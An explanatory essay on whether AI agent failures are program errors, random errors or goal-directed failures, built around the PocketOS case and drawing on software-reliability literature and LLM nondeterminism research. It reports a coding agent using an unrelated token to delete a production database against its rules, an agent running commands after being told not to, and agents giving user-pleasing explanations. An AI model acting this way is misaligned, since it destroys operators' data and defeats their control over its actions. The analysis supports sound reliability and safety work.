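# Program error, random error and goal-directed failure: what kind of failure an AI system's is, and what to call it

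## The dispute and the terms it needs

When an AI system does harm in use, people tend to explain it in one of three ways. Many engineers see a program error, the ordinary bug that all software has. Others see random error, since a system whose output varies from run to run will occasionally produce a bad result. The third explanation is goal-directed failure, which means that the system took the harmful step because it served an objective nobody wanted the system to pursue. The dispute sharpened in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI models. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* dates "the agentic hacking era" from that event. A smaller incident from that spring raises the same questions and is easier to follow.

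### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted its production database, the live database those firms depended on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a version of the software used to test changes before customers see them. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it searched for an API token, a string of characters that authorizes the sender to give commands to an outside service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, to delete a storage volume. That volume held the production database. Railway's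 servers did not require confirmation, and the volume was gone nine seconds later.

The backups seemed to have gone with it, and the newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people came to collect cars from firms that had no record of them, while Crane rebuilt bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed on the Monday that the data was back. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the data could be recovered because Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite, and the deletion had only made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable.

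Two pieces of software were involved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is a language model, a trained network that produces text, including instructions that other software carries out. Cursor, the coding tool that PocketOS used, was the harness, the conventional program that calls the model repeatedly and executes the actions it proposes. The harness sends the model a text containing the task, some standing rules and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns more text, which may include a command. The harness runs any command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. A language model working towards a task over many steps in such a loop is usually called an "agent". People dispute whether the word is apt, but it is short and widely used.

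The loop explains how the agent could break the explicit safety rules PocketOS had given it, which puzzled many readers of Crane's post. The rules were part of the text sent to the model, and nothing in Railway's systems enforced them. Crane calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing".

The deletion was also a deployment failure, meaning that it happened in real use rather than in a test or an evaluation. PocketOS used the staging environment to test its own product, not the agent, which was doing real work for a paying customer.

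### One loss, three causes

The same loss could have happened without the agent. Suppose PocketOS had a nightly clean-up script meant to delete any volume that nobody had used for ninety days. On 24 April, it should have deleted only volumes last used before 24 January. If the programmer had reversed the comparison, the script would instead have deleted every volume last used after that date, including, on its first run, the production database, which was in use that afternoon. Running the script again on the restored volumes with the same date would delete the same ones. Anyone who read the line carefully could see the mistake, and reversing one symbol would fix it. This would be a program error, a failure that comes from a fault in a conventional program or in its specification.

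Now suppose the comparison is replaced with a classifier, a trained model that sorts things into categories, in this case "live" and "disposable". To save time, it reads a random handful of files from each volume. It labels the production database correctly nearly every night. On 24 April the handful happens to consist of old test records, so the classifier labels the database "disposable" and a correctly written script deletes the volume. A company with fifty live volumes makes 18,250 of these checks a year. If each check has a one in ten thousand chance of this error, the company should expect to lose a little under two volumes annually. There is no reversed symbol to fix, but the company can lower the rate with larger samples, better training, or a second check between the label and the deletion. The deletion is a random failure, one that occurs on some runs of the same task and not on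 others.

In the remaining version, an agent has the task of getting the staging environment to work, but a credential mismatch on one volume prevents this. Deleting the volume would remove the mismatch, so the agent deletes it. PocketOS wanted a working staging environment and also wanted its data to survive, but the objective that shaped the agent's choice of steps covered only the first. That makes the loss a goal-directed failure. "Objective" need not imply a feeling or a conscious wish; it means that the agent took this step because of what the step would achieve. If this explanation is right, removing one permission may not fix much, because the agent would still have the same objective and face the same obstacle, and it might find another way to remove that obstacle.

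Railway's log could show the same valid command in every version, and Saturday at the rental counter would be equally bad. For some purposes, the cause hardly matters. After the incident, Railway made every deletion through its API reversible for 48 hours, which protects customers against a bad script, a bad label or a bad plan. But the cause matters a good deal to anyone who has to predict the next loss. Someone who has found the reversed comparison in the script can list the volumes it will delete tonight. With the classifier, they can estimate how many volumes will be deleted in a year, but not which ones. With the agent, they would have to ask which other tasks contain an obstacle that a destructive act would clear, and that act might not be a deletion.

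### Specification, fault and failure

Engineers had terms for much of this before language models existed. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, treat faults, errors and failures as the threats to a system's dependability. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) takes its definitions from Laprie. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the clean-up script, the fault is the reversed symbol, present since the programmer typed it. The error is tonight's list of volumes to delete, which includes the production database, and the failure is the deletion.

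A fault is "adjudged or hypothesized" because people observe a failure but have to infer what caused it. Two engineers can fully agree about what happened on 24 April and still disagree about what was defective.

Usage varies between standards. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be the human action that leads to a wrong result and a fault is the trace of that error in the software. The error therefore comes before the fault, rather than after it as in Laprie's scheme. The two least confusing terms are "fault", for the defect that causes a failure, and "failure", for an event in which a system does not do what people wanted. "Bug" is the everyday word for a fault.

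All of these definitions depend on what the system should have done. *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016) calls this the specification, an agreed description of how a system responds, and counts any departure from it as a failure. But people write down only part of what they want. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee pointed to the documentation, which warned that the API command would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". Railway's server worked correctly on 24 April by that written specification, but it failed to do what Railway intended. When Crane told Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, what had happened, Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", and Abdelwahab writes that the company's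 philosophy had always been to make every action reversible.

So "specification" has to cover a system's intended requirements as well as its written ones, and a missing requirement counts as a fault. Laprie's definition allows this, since it includes specification mistakes among the possible faults.

These terms are even harder to apply to trained models. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) counts text with the wrong meaning as a failure, and places the possible faults in the algorithm, the model's design or the quality of its data. An engineer looking for the fault behind a bad sentence may therefore find no faulty line of code, only a large body of training text and a network that tends to produce such sentences.

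### Several causes at once

The real PocketOS deletion fits none of the three answers neatly, though much of it looks like program error. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also delete production data. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's dashboard, while a deletion made through the API took effect immediately. PocketOS would have kept its database if the token had covered only domains, or if the API had had the same delay as the dashboard. These are faults in conventional software or its specification, and a careless human with the same token could have run into them.

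They do not explain why the agent sent the command. Abdelwahab gives two explanations. He says the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated", which attributes a goal to it, but he also calls it a "next word predictor machine", which suggests that nobody should look for a goal. Chance may also have played a part. Software that runs a language model usually picks each next word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same task can go differently on a second attempt. Neither Crane nor Railway reports a second attempt, so their accounts cannot show whether the deletion was a one-in-a-thousand accident or close to certain in that situation.

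The agent's own explanation is further evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote what Crane calls a confession. It said that it had deleted the volume to "fix" the credential mismatch and had guessed that the deletion would affect staging only. The stated aim fits a goal-directed failure. The guess complicates that reading, because an agent that was wrong about the command's reach might have had an objective that PocketOS would have been content with. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* warns against taking the explanation at face value, because models generate such statements from patterns in their training data and from the conversation in front of them, and earlier studies found that agents can produce what pleases the user. An angry question is likely to produce an abject apology, whatever caused the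 deletion.

One event can have several causes, which the engineering literature describes as a chain. In *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications*, a fault leads to an error, the error leads to a failure, and one system's failure can count as a fault for whoever uses that system. At PocketOS the model proposed a destructive command, the harness ran it, the token authorised it and the API provided no way to undo it. Crane describes the result as a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a backup failure together. Someone who calls the incident a program error may be right about the token without having described what the model did. One has to say which link in the chain an answer is about before asking which answer is correct.

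### What kind of failure, and who answers for it

Most of the public argument about PocketOS was about blame. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. *Empty Pockets*, an article on the programmers' site The Daily WTF, also asked why PocketOS had stored such a token among its files. Crane says the company would never have done so had it known what the token could do. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, divides control over an agent between the developer who builds it, the deployer who gives it access and the user who sets the task. Deciding which people or companies are responsible does not settle what kind of failure occurred, because that depends on its causes.

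People confuse the two partly because each diagnosis can serve as an excuse. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, identified in 1996. One is the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that none of them plainly caused the harm. Another is the word "bug", which lets developers present a defect as a natural hazard of programming. The paper extends this point to statistical error, using the example of an imagined system that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. Its developers can dismiss each wrong diagnosis as part of the expected 6 per cent and, if accuracy falls well below the promised figure, call that a bug. A further barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. Talk of an intelligent system that acts for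 itself shifts blame onto something that cannot bear it, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting.

The kind of failure does not by itself excuse a company, which can be answerable for a typing mistake it should have caught, for an error rate it knew about, or for leaving a powerful access token within an agent's reach.

The confusion also runs the other way, when people treat a view about who is responsible as an account of the cause. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, objected to language that treats agents as persons. Zweifel-Keegan reports Ferguson's argument that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This may well be right about who should answer for an agent, but it would leave out part of what happened at PocketOS, because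 by Crane's account nobody asked the agent to delete anything. Brinsa, who sympathises with Ferguson, concedes that the agent broke its written rules, but adds that it never went beyond the access it had.

Still, a judgement about responsibility sometimes needs the diagnosis. The law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate subcommittee that hacking laws fit agents badly. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer. If no person intended the access, how the agent came to attempt it matters a great deal. Deciding what a company could have foreseen raises a similar difficulty. A company that knows its classifier mislabels one live volume in ten thousand cannot claim that losing one was unforeseeable. It is harder to say what Cursor could have foreseen in April 2026, but Crane points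 to a case from December 2025 in which a user typed an instruction to run nothing, and the agent acknowledged it and then ran further commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly attributed that incident to "a critical bug".

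## Faults and failures in conventional programs

A member of Cursor's team called the December incident a "bug", a term from conventional programming, where people write every instruction the machine follows. An engineer can sometimes trace a failure in such a program to one wrong letter.

### From fault to failure

A student made such a mistake in a software reliability experiment described in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The task was to write a missile defence program that receives radar echoes as points on a plane and works out whether to launch an interceptor. At one place, the program passes the x and y coordinates of three points to a function. The student typed y[i] instead of y[j], which gave the second point the y coordinate of the first.

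In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the wrong letter is a dormant fault until some input activates it. If the first two points lie at the same height, y[i] and y[j] are equal and the mistake makes no difference. Most other inputs activate the fault, and the program then holds a point that the radar never detected. This false point is the error, the wrong internal state. It may be harmless, because the function may give the same answer for the false point as for the true one, or the program may never use the answer. A failure occurs only if the error makes the output wrong.

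Most of the errors must have disappeared before they could affect the output, since the program failed on only 1,297 of a million test cases. Knight and Leveson were surprised that a major fault could cause so few failures in a program that uses many such coordinates.

### A failure rate without chance

That program does not depend on chance, and it does not wear out. A disk that worked yesterday may break today under the same load because its physical parts deteriorate, but the program's text does not change, and every copy has the same wrong letter. A second disk is good protection because two disks seldom break at the same moment, whereas a second copy of the program would fail on exactly the same inputs as the first.

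Avižienis and colleagues describe "software aging", which resembles wear. A running program gradually accumulates errors, for instance because it never releases memory it has finished using. The fault was in the program from the start, though, and a restart clears the errors only until they build up again.

Failures of this kind are systematic, meaning they recur whenever the same conditions do. If the program fails on a particular set of echoes, it will fail on that set every time, so the figure of 1,297 in a million measures how common the triggering inputs are.

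People who use a program rarely know which inputs trigger its faults, so they have to treat the next failure as a matter of chance. Suppose that one use in 10,000 triggers a fault, and that each use is an independent draw from the same mix of inputs. The chance that 10,000 uses in a row are harmless is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent. This is less than 100 per cent because the trigger may turn up twice in one batch of 10,000 uses and not at all in another. After 30,000 uses, the chance of at least one failure is about 95 per cent.

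These numbers hold only while the mix of inputs stays the same. The same program will fail every time for a customer who enters only the triggering input, and never for someone who repeats one harmless input 10,000 times.

The same arithmetic explains how faults get past testing. Knight and Leveson accepted a student's program only after it had passed 200 randomly generated cases. A program that fails 1,297 times in a million has a 77 per cent chance of passing such a test. A longer test would catch more faults, but the number of cases needed rises steeply for rarer failures. It takes about 30,000 cases without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a program fails less than once in 10,000 uses, and about three billion to be as confident that it fails less than once in a billion. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software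 Reliability* that statistical methods cannot measure the reliability of software on which lives depend.

### Bugs that vanish

A systematic failure can still be very hard to repeat. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, studied computers made by Tandem, which were designed to keep running when parts of them failed. Gray called a bug that fails on every retry a "Bohrbug", after the solid Bohr atom. A "Heisenbug", named after Heisenberg, the physicist who formulated the uncertainty principle, goes away when someone looks for it. In an interview quoted in Open Query's *Interesting article on RDBMS & Heisenbugs*, Bruce Lindsay, who was present when the word was coined, explains that when an engineer switches on tracing or changes a setting to find the bug, that change makes the problem go away. Such bugs often depend on several processes running at once, or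 on where the program's data is stored in memory.

Gray guessed that Tandem's four million lines of code still contained several thousand bugs after testing, yet they caused few outages. He conjectured that testing had removed most of the Bohrbugs, and that the remaining bugs caused failures only under rare conditions, such as full storage or two processes reaching the same data in an unlucky order. To test this, he checked the error logs of one program, the spooler, on several dozen systems. When one spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and a second process tried the operation again. Only one of the 132 software faults stopped the second process as well. Avižienis and colleagues likewise hold that most of the faults left in large programs are "elusive", with triggers too intricate to reproduce reliably.

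A failure that disappears on a second attempt may not be random, even if it looks random to the user. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, another student forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, so the function returned whatever was in that part of memory. That value was acceptable on some calls and not on others, and the program failed 607 times in a million. The failures depended partly on the contents of memory, although nobody had intended them to matter.

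Gray describes a backup design that runs the same instructions on two processors in lockstep. It copes well with broken hardware but does not protect against Heisenbugs, because both processors reach the bug in the same state and fail in the same way. A retry usually succeeds because conditions have changed slightly. Being unable to reproduce a failure therefore does not show that chance caused it.

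### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A second program by a different author might give protection where a second copy does not. In N-version programming, several people write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works well if separate authors make unrelated mistakes, and Knight and Leveson designed an experiment to test whether they do.

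Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of the missile program and were told not to discuss it with one another. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another version that had already been run on several million. They estimated that a million such cases correspond to about twenty years of operation. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

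At those failure rates, unrelated mistakes would have made two or more versions fail together on about 126 of the million cases. Two or more versions actually failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many, and eight failed together on two of them. The students had not picked up the mistakes from their classmates, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all appeared at both universities.

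One of these faults concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Four students made a different mistake by comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Yet this fault made more than one version fail on the same case only eight times.

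Separately written versions of a program may fail together because some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people make mistakes on the hard parts. The evidence comes from students writing short programs for a single task, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described it inaccurately. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied how such faults arise and concluded that minor changes in the way people develop the versions would do little to reduce the shared failures. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people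 have begun to experiment with them.

Several programs failed in the same way at the same moment, and the only thing connecting the failures was a tricky piece of geometry.

### When the specification is wrong

Voting among versions doesn't help if the specification is wrong, because every version will implement the same mistake. Knight and Leveson tried to rule this out by using a specification that had been tested in an earlier experiment, but most projects don't have one. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish specifications that leave something out from those that state something false, and note that people may recognise the failure only by its consequences.

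In Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), Yoav Hollander, who has spent years on methods for testing chips and self-driving vehicles, describes a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a wheelchair user who was trying to get off a crossing. Nobody had written that a robot can be unsafe while doing nothing, because nobody had thought of it. Hollander calls such faults "obvious after discovery, impossible to enumerate before it", and says in his experience they kill more projects and people than ordinary coding mistakes do. He thinks much misalignment, the gap between what an AI system pursues and what people intend, is bug-like in the same way.

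Nancy Leveson later built a theory of accidents around cases in which no part breaks. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The lander's legs normally produced a brief signal as they unfolded during the descent. The software most probably treated this signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. The legs worked and the program met its requirements, but those requirements did not describe the signal.

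Such an accident happens because people failed to foresee how the parts would work together, not because a part broke. Software has made these interactions much harder to foresee. UnHerd (2017) quotes a researcher with 35 years in software safety, who recalls a time when engineers could think through every state a machine might get into.

### The Morris worm

A program error can also do far more harm than the program's author wanted. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The internet then linked just over 60,000 computers (Spafford, 1991, *The Internet Worm Incident*). *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) estimates that the worm reached at least one in twenty of them, which would be about 3,000, and that administrators at the affected sites spent at least a day fighting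 it.

Morris had tried to limit the copying. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, and normally left it alone if it answered yes. But Morris worried that administrators would protect their computers by programming them to answer yes falsely, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. A computer that answered yes 70 times would get about ten extra copies.

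Someone watching that night could have said, accurately, that a program was breaking into computers, spreading without their owners' consent and getting round an obvious defence. The program did all this by following a fixed rule. It was Morris who had foreseen the defence, and his bad estimate caused the excess copying. Anyone with the code could find this out by reading it. Teams at Berkeley and MIT did so, according to a report in the RFC series (the internet's technical documents), and what they learned let them remove the worm and keep it from coming back.

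A program surprising its author is therefore weak evidence that it had an objective of its own. Turing (1950) rejected the belief that machines can never surprise us. He said that they often surprised him, mainly because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought the belief rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had a small, completely fixed program running in Manchester that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough about the program from its replies to predict how it would respond to new numbers.

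### Whether software can malfunction

In the same paper, Turing distinguishes two ways in which a machine can be wrong. An "error of functioning" is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An "error of conclusion" can arise only when people attach a meaning to the output, as when a machine types a false equation. The missile program made errors of conclusion, since the hardware carried out every instruction correctly but the result was false as a statement about the radar echoes. Turing adds that a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction must be expected to reach a false one occasionally, even if there is no mistake in its program.

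Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that, strictly speaking, software cannot malfunction. They divide malfunction into two kinds. An object "dysfunctions" when it does its job less reliably or less well than one can expect of its type, like a starter motor with missing teeth that sometimes fails to start the car. It "misfunctions" when it does its job but has a harmful and avoidable side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats in the user's hands.

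Some argue that a single copy of a program cannot malfunction. One starter motor can be worse than others of its model, but all copies of a program have the same design, so if one copy performs worse than the rest, the hardware is to blame. If a programmer means to multiply x by y but writes x + y, every copy will add the numbers, as the code requires. The programmer has made a design mistake, but no copy has malfunctioned.

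They make one limited exception, for a whole type of software. If one word processor restarted whenever a user indented text in a right-to-left language, and a comparable one did not, the first type could be said to misfunction. They add that even this is ultimately an error of design or specification.

In 2008, an update to the online game *EVE Online* used a file called boot.ini, which was also the name of a file that the operating system needed to start. Several thousand computers would not start afterwards. Floridi and colleagues attribute this to the engineer's design rather than to a malfunctioning copy, because every copy of the update had the same flaw.

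De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, object that this argument treats software as a self-contained unit through which an engineer completely controls a machine. Modern software is too complex for any technique to reliably find every fault. Many other people's choices also affect how a program is built and run, so its performance can get worse even when no hardware has failed and nobody has made a design error. The *EVE Online* update did its damage only in combination with another company's operating system. It is fair to reply that the engineer should have known about such an important file name, but this reply is less convincing when a program depends on hundreds of components that strangers wrote and keep changing.

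The objection refutes the claim that every failure without broken hardware is a design error. It does not refute the more modest point that when all copies of a program fail on the same input, it makes no sense to look for a defective copy. The customer who wanted x times y and received x + y has still suffered a failure, since failure depends on what people wanted from the program, but the fault is in the design that all the copies share.

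### Repair

That makes repair simple in principle, because correcting the design once corrects every copy. Knight and Leveson corrected all 45 faults they found in their 27 programs, and they could switch the corrections on selectively, which makes it possible to test a diagnosis. The program should fail on the same 1,297 cases as before when the correction for the wrong letter is off, and those failures should stop when it is on.

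A specification fault also has a location, even when the fault is a missing sentence. Hollander's robot needs a requirement about where it may stand still, and then a matching change to its program. This removes the failure at the crossing, but not failures from other missing requirements that nobody has thought of yet.

Each repair is more programming, so it can introduce new faults. Gray reports that a high percentage of outages at Tandem came from known bugs for which a fix existed but had not reached the failing machine. Customers had some reason to wait, because new and recently changed systems failed more often than old ones. The company's study advised customers to install a software fix early only if the bug was causing outages.

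An engineer can easily check a repair to a Bohrbug by rerunning the input that caused the failure. One successful rerun is little evidence that a Heisenbug has been repaired, because a second attempt usually succeeds even without a repair.

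## Random failure in algorithms and trained models

Some programs draw random numbers, and their designers know in advance that some of the answers may be wrong. A Heisenbug, by contrast, only seems to depend on chance.

### Error by design

Encryption software needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long, and proving that a number of that size is prime takes much more work than showing that it almost certainly is. Many programs therefore use the Miller–Rabin test, which Michael Rabin put into its random form in 1980. The program picks a random base smaller than the number n it is testing, raises the base to the power n − 1 and divides the result by n. If n is prime, the remainder is 1. The program then halves the exponent and repeats the calculation. If n is prime, the new remainder is 1 or n − 1. The program keeps halving the exponent and checking for 1 or n − 1 as long as the remainder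 is 1 and the exponent is even. A remainder that breaks either rule proves that n is composite, meaning that it is not prime.

The number 91 is not prime, because it equals 7 × 13. If the program picks 2 as the base, the first remainder is 64, which shows that 91 cannot be prime. If it picks 10, the first remainder is 1 and the second, for the exponent 45, is 90. A prime could also give these remainders, so 91 passes. Of the 90 possible bases, 91 passes with 18, so one round of the test is wrong about 91 one time in five.

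Mathematicians have proved that no composite number passes the test for more than a quarter of the bases. The chance that a composite passes ten rounds with independent random bases is therefore at most 1 in 4^10, or 1 in 1,048,576. After twenty rounds, the chance is below one in a trillion. A prime passes every round, so the only possible error is accepting a composite as prime.

People don't call the remaining error a bug. The user sets its rate by choosing the number of rounds, and numbers that pass such a test without being proved prime even have a name, "industrial-grade primes". A program that carries out the test can still have a bug. The proof of the error rate covers only fresh random bases, and if the program used the same ten bases every time, certain composites would pass all ten rounds on every run.

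### Measured error rates

No such proof exists for the typical trained model. Its developers instead estimate its error rate by running it on examples with known answers and counting the mistakes. A figure like one in ten thousand for the clean-up classifier would come from this kind of measurement. It would hold only for inputs like those examples, whereas the Miller–Rabin bound holds for every composite number, even one that an attacker picks to fool the test.

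*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives an example from Blocksworld, a toy problem about stacking blocks. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to judge whether plans for moving the blocks were valid. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones, so it was wrong about 39 plans out of 100. That overall error rate depends on the share of plans that were valid. With the same error rates on valid and invalid plans, GPT-4 would have been wrong about 10 per cent of the time if nine plans in ten had been valid, and about 76 per cent of the time if only one in ten had been.

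Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that people should assess reliability for a stated user and stated conditions of use. The simplest estimate, as with a biased coin, is the number of failures divided by the number of trials. That works if the test cases come from the same mix as real use, one trial does not affect the next, the system stays the same, and the answers are marked correctly. All of these assumptions are doubtful for language models. Earlier turns of a conversation affect later ones, and two thousand observations that depend on one another can contain far less information than two thousand independent ones. Providers also change the service, and the marker may be another fallible model.

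Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, are more doubtful that the traditional engineering definition of reliability fits agents. It defines reliability as the probability of working without failure for a given period under given conditions, but nobody can list in advance the web pages, tools and instructions that an agent will meet. Zhao replies in effect that the definition still applies and only the modelling gets harder. That seems right for an agent that settles billing disputes, because a company can sample last month's disputes. Zhao's reply is less useful for a coding agent. PocketOS could have measured how often its agent completed routine staging tasks and still have learned little about what the agent would do when it met a credential mismatch and found a stray token.

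Even inputs that a person would consider the same can produce different results. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tests each question in several wordings. It calls a question "reliable" if the model answers every version correctly, "brittle" if it answers only some correctly, and "absent" if it answers none correctly. These labels also cover only the wordings tested.

A trained model has no single faulty expression, like the student's y[i], that an engineer can correct. Its answers depend on its weights, often billions of numbers set during training, and many of them contribute to each answer. Retraining the model to correct one answer can change others, so the engineer has to measure the error rate again.

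Nobody can count the faults in such a network, but this matters less because the number of faults is a poor guide to reliability even in ordinary software. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent one failure every fifty years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

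### Asking again

Repeating the Miller–Rabin test works well because each new base gives another chance to detect a composite number. Asking a trained model the same question again helps only to the extent that its errors are independent, and they often are not.

*EarthRecord* (2026), a study of AI agents that interpret satellite images, put 226 questions to each of twelve models three times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 193 correctly every time, 20 wrongly every time, and the other 13 with mixed results. Altogether, 76 of its 678 answers (11 per cent) were wrong. If the errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, it would probably not have got any question wrong all three times.

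Taking the majority answer would therefore have helped very little. Claude Opus 5.5 got about 25 questions wrong in an average run, and a majority vote over the three runs would have got 23 wrong. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have got only about eight wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna varied much more, with mixed results on 100 questions, but voting would not have helped it either. It got about 135 questions wrong per run and would have got 136 wrong by majority, because on many of the mixed questions it was wrong in two of the three runs.

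The three runs can differ in their random draws, but they share the question, the model and what it learned in training, much as Knight and Leveson's students all faced the same awkward piece of geometry. In some cases the answer key may be wrong instead, and a model that answers correctly every time will be marked wrong every time. Rabanser and colleagues used a customer-service test called τ-bench, in which other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and they kept only the 26 sound ones.

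By the definitions used here, the 20 questions are systematic failures and only the 13 mixed ones involve random failure.

### Is randomness what sets language models apart?

The software around a language model draws each next token, a word or piece of a word, partly at random, using probabilities that the model calculates. Many people would say that this is why the model is unreliable. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick a less probable token. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same answer.

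In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers sent a Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

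The variation begins with rounding. Computers store the numbers in these calculations with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can affect the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, the result is 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it starts with 10^20, subtracts 10^20 and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. Thinking Machines ruled out a popular explanation, that a graphics processor does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, because repeating one matrix multiplication on the same processor gives exactly the same result every time.

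A server processes requests from many customers in batches, which vary in size with how busy it is. Its software may add numbers in a different order depending on the batch size, so other people's requests can alter the last digits of the probabilities. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different text. The output can therefore vary without any random sampling because, as with a Heisenbug, it depends on a hidden condition.

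Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Exact repetition makes a repair easier to check, but it does not make the answers correct. If the single remaining answer had given a false birthplace, all 1,000 copies would have given it too. If Claude Opus 5.5 repeated itself exactly, it would get each of the 13 mixed questions either always right or always wrong. The 20 it already gets wrong every time would probably stay wrong. A user who changed a word in the request might still get a different answer, just as a new set of radar echoes could make the missile program fail.

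Variation can also be harmless, as with "Queens, New York" and "New York City", which are both correct. The Miller–Rabin test is extremely reliable because it draws random numbers. Randomness therefore cannot be what sets language models apart, especially since a model can repeat itself exactly and remain unreliable. The larger difference is that no proof supports their error rates, and there is no single place where an engineer could correct their errors.

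### Measures of consistency

Variation still matters to people who rely on a model, because an average score does not show it. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five and refuses it on the other two. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60 per cent of tasks has the same average, but its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to a person.

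To separate the two cases, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 for five successes or five failures, and 0.04 for three successes out of five. The average over all tasks is the agent's outcome consistency. They tested 15 models on the 26 τ-bench tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves searching the web and handling files.

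Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of solving a problem. Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the researchers' overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. The researchers used two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and newer models have since replaced the latest ones they tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

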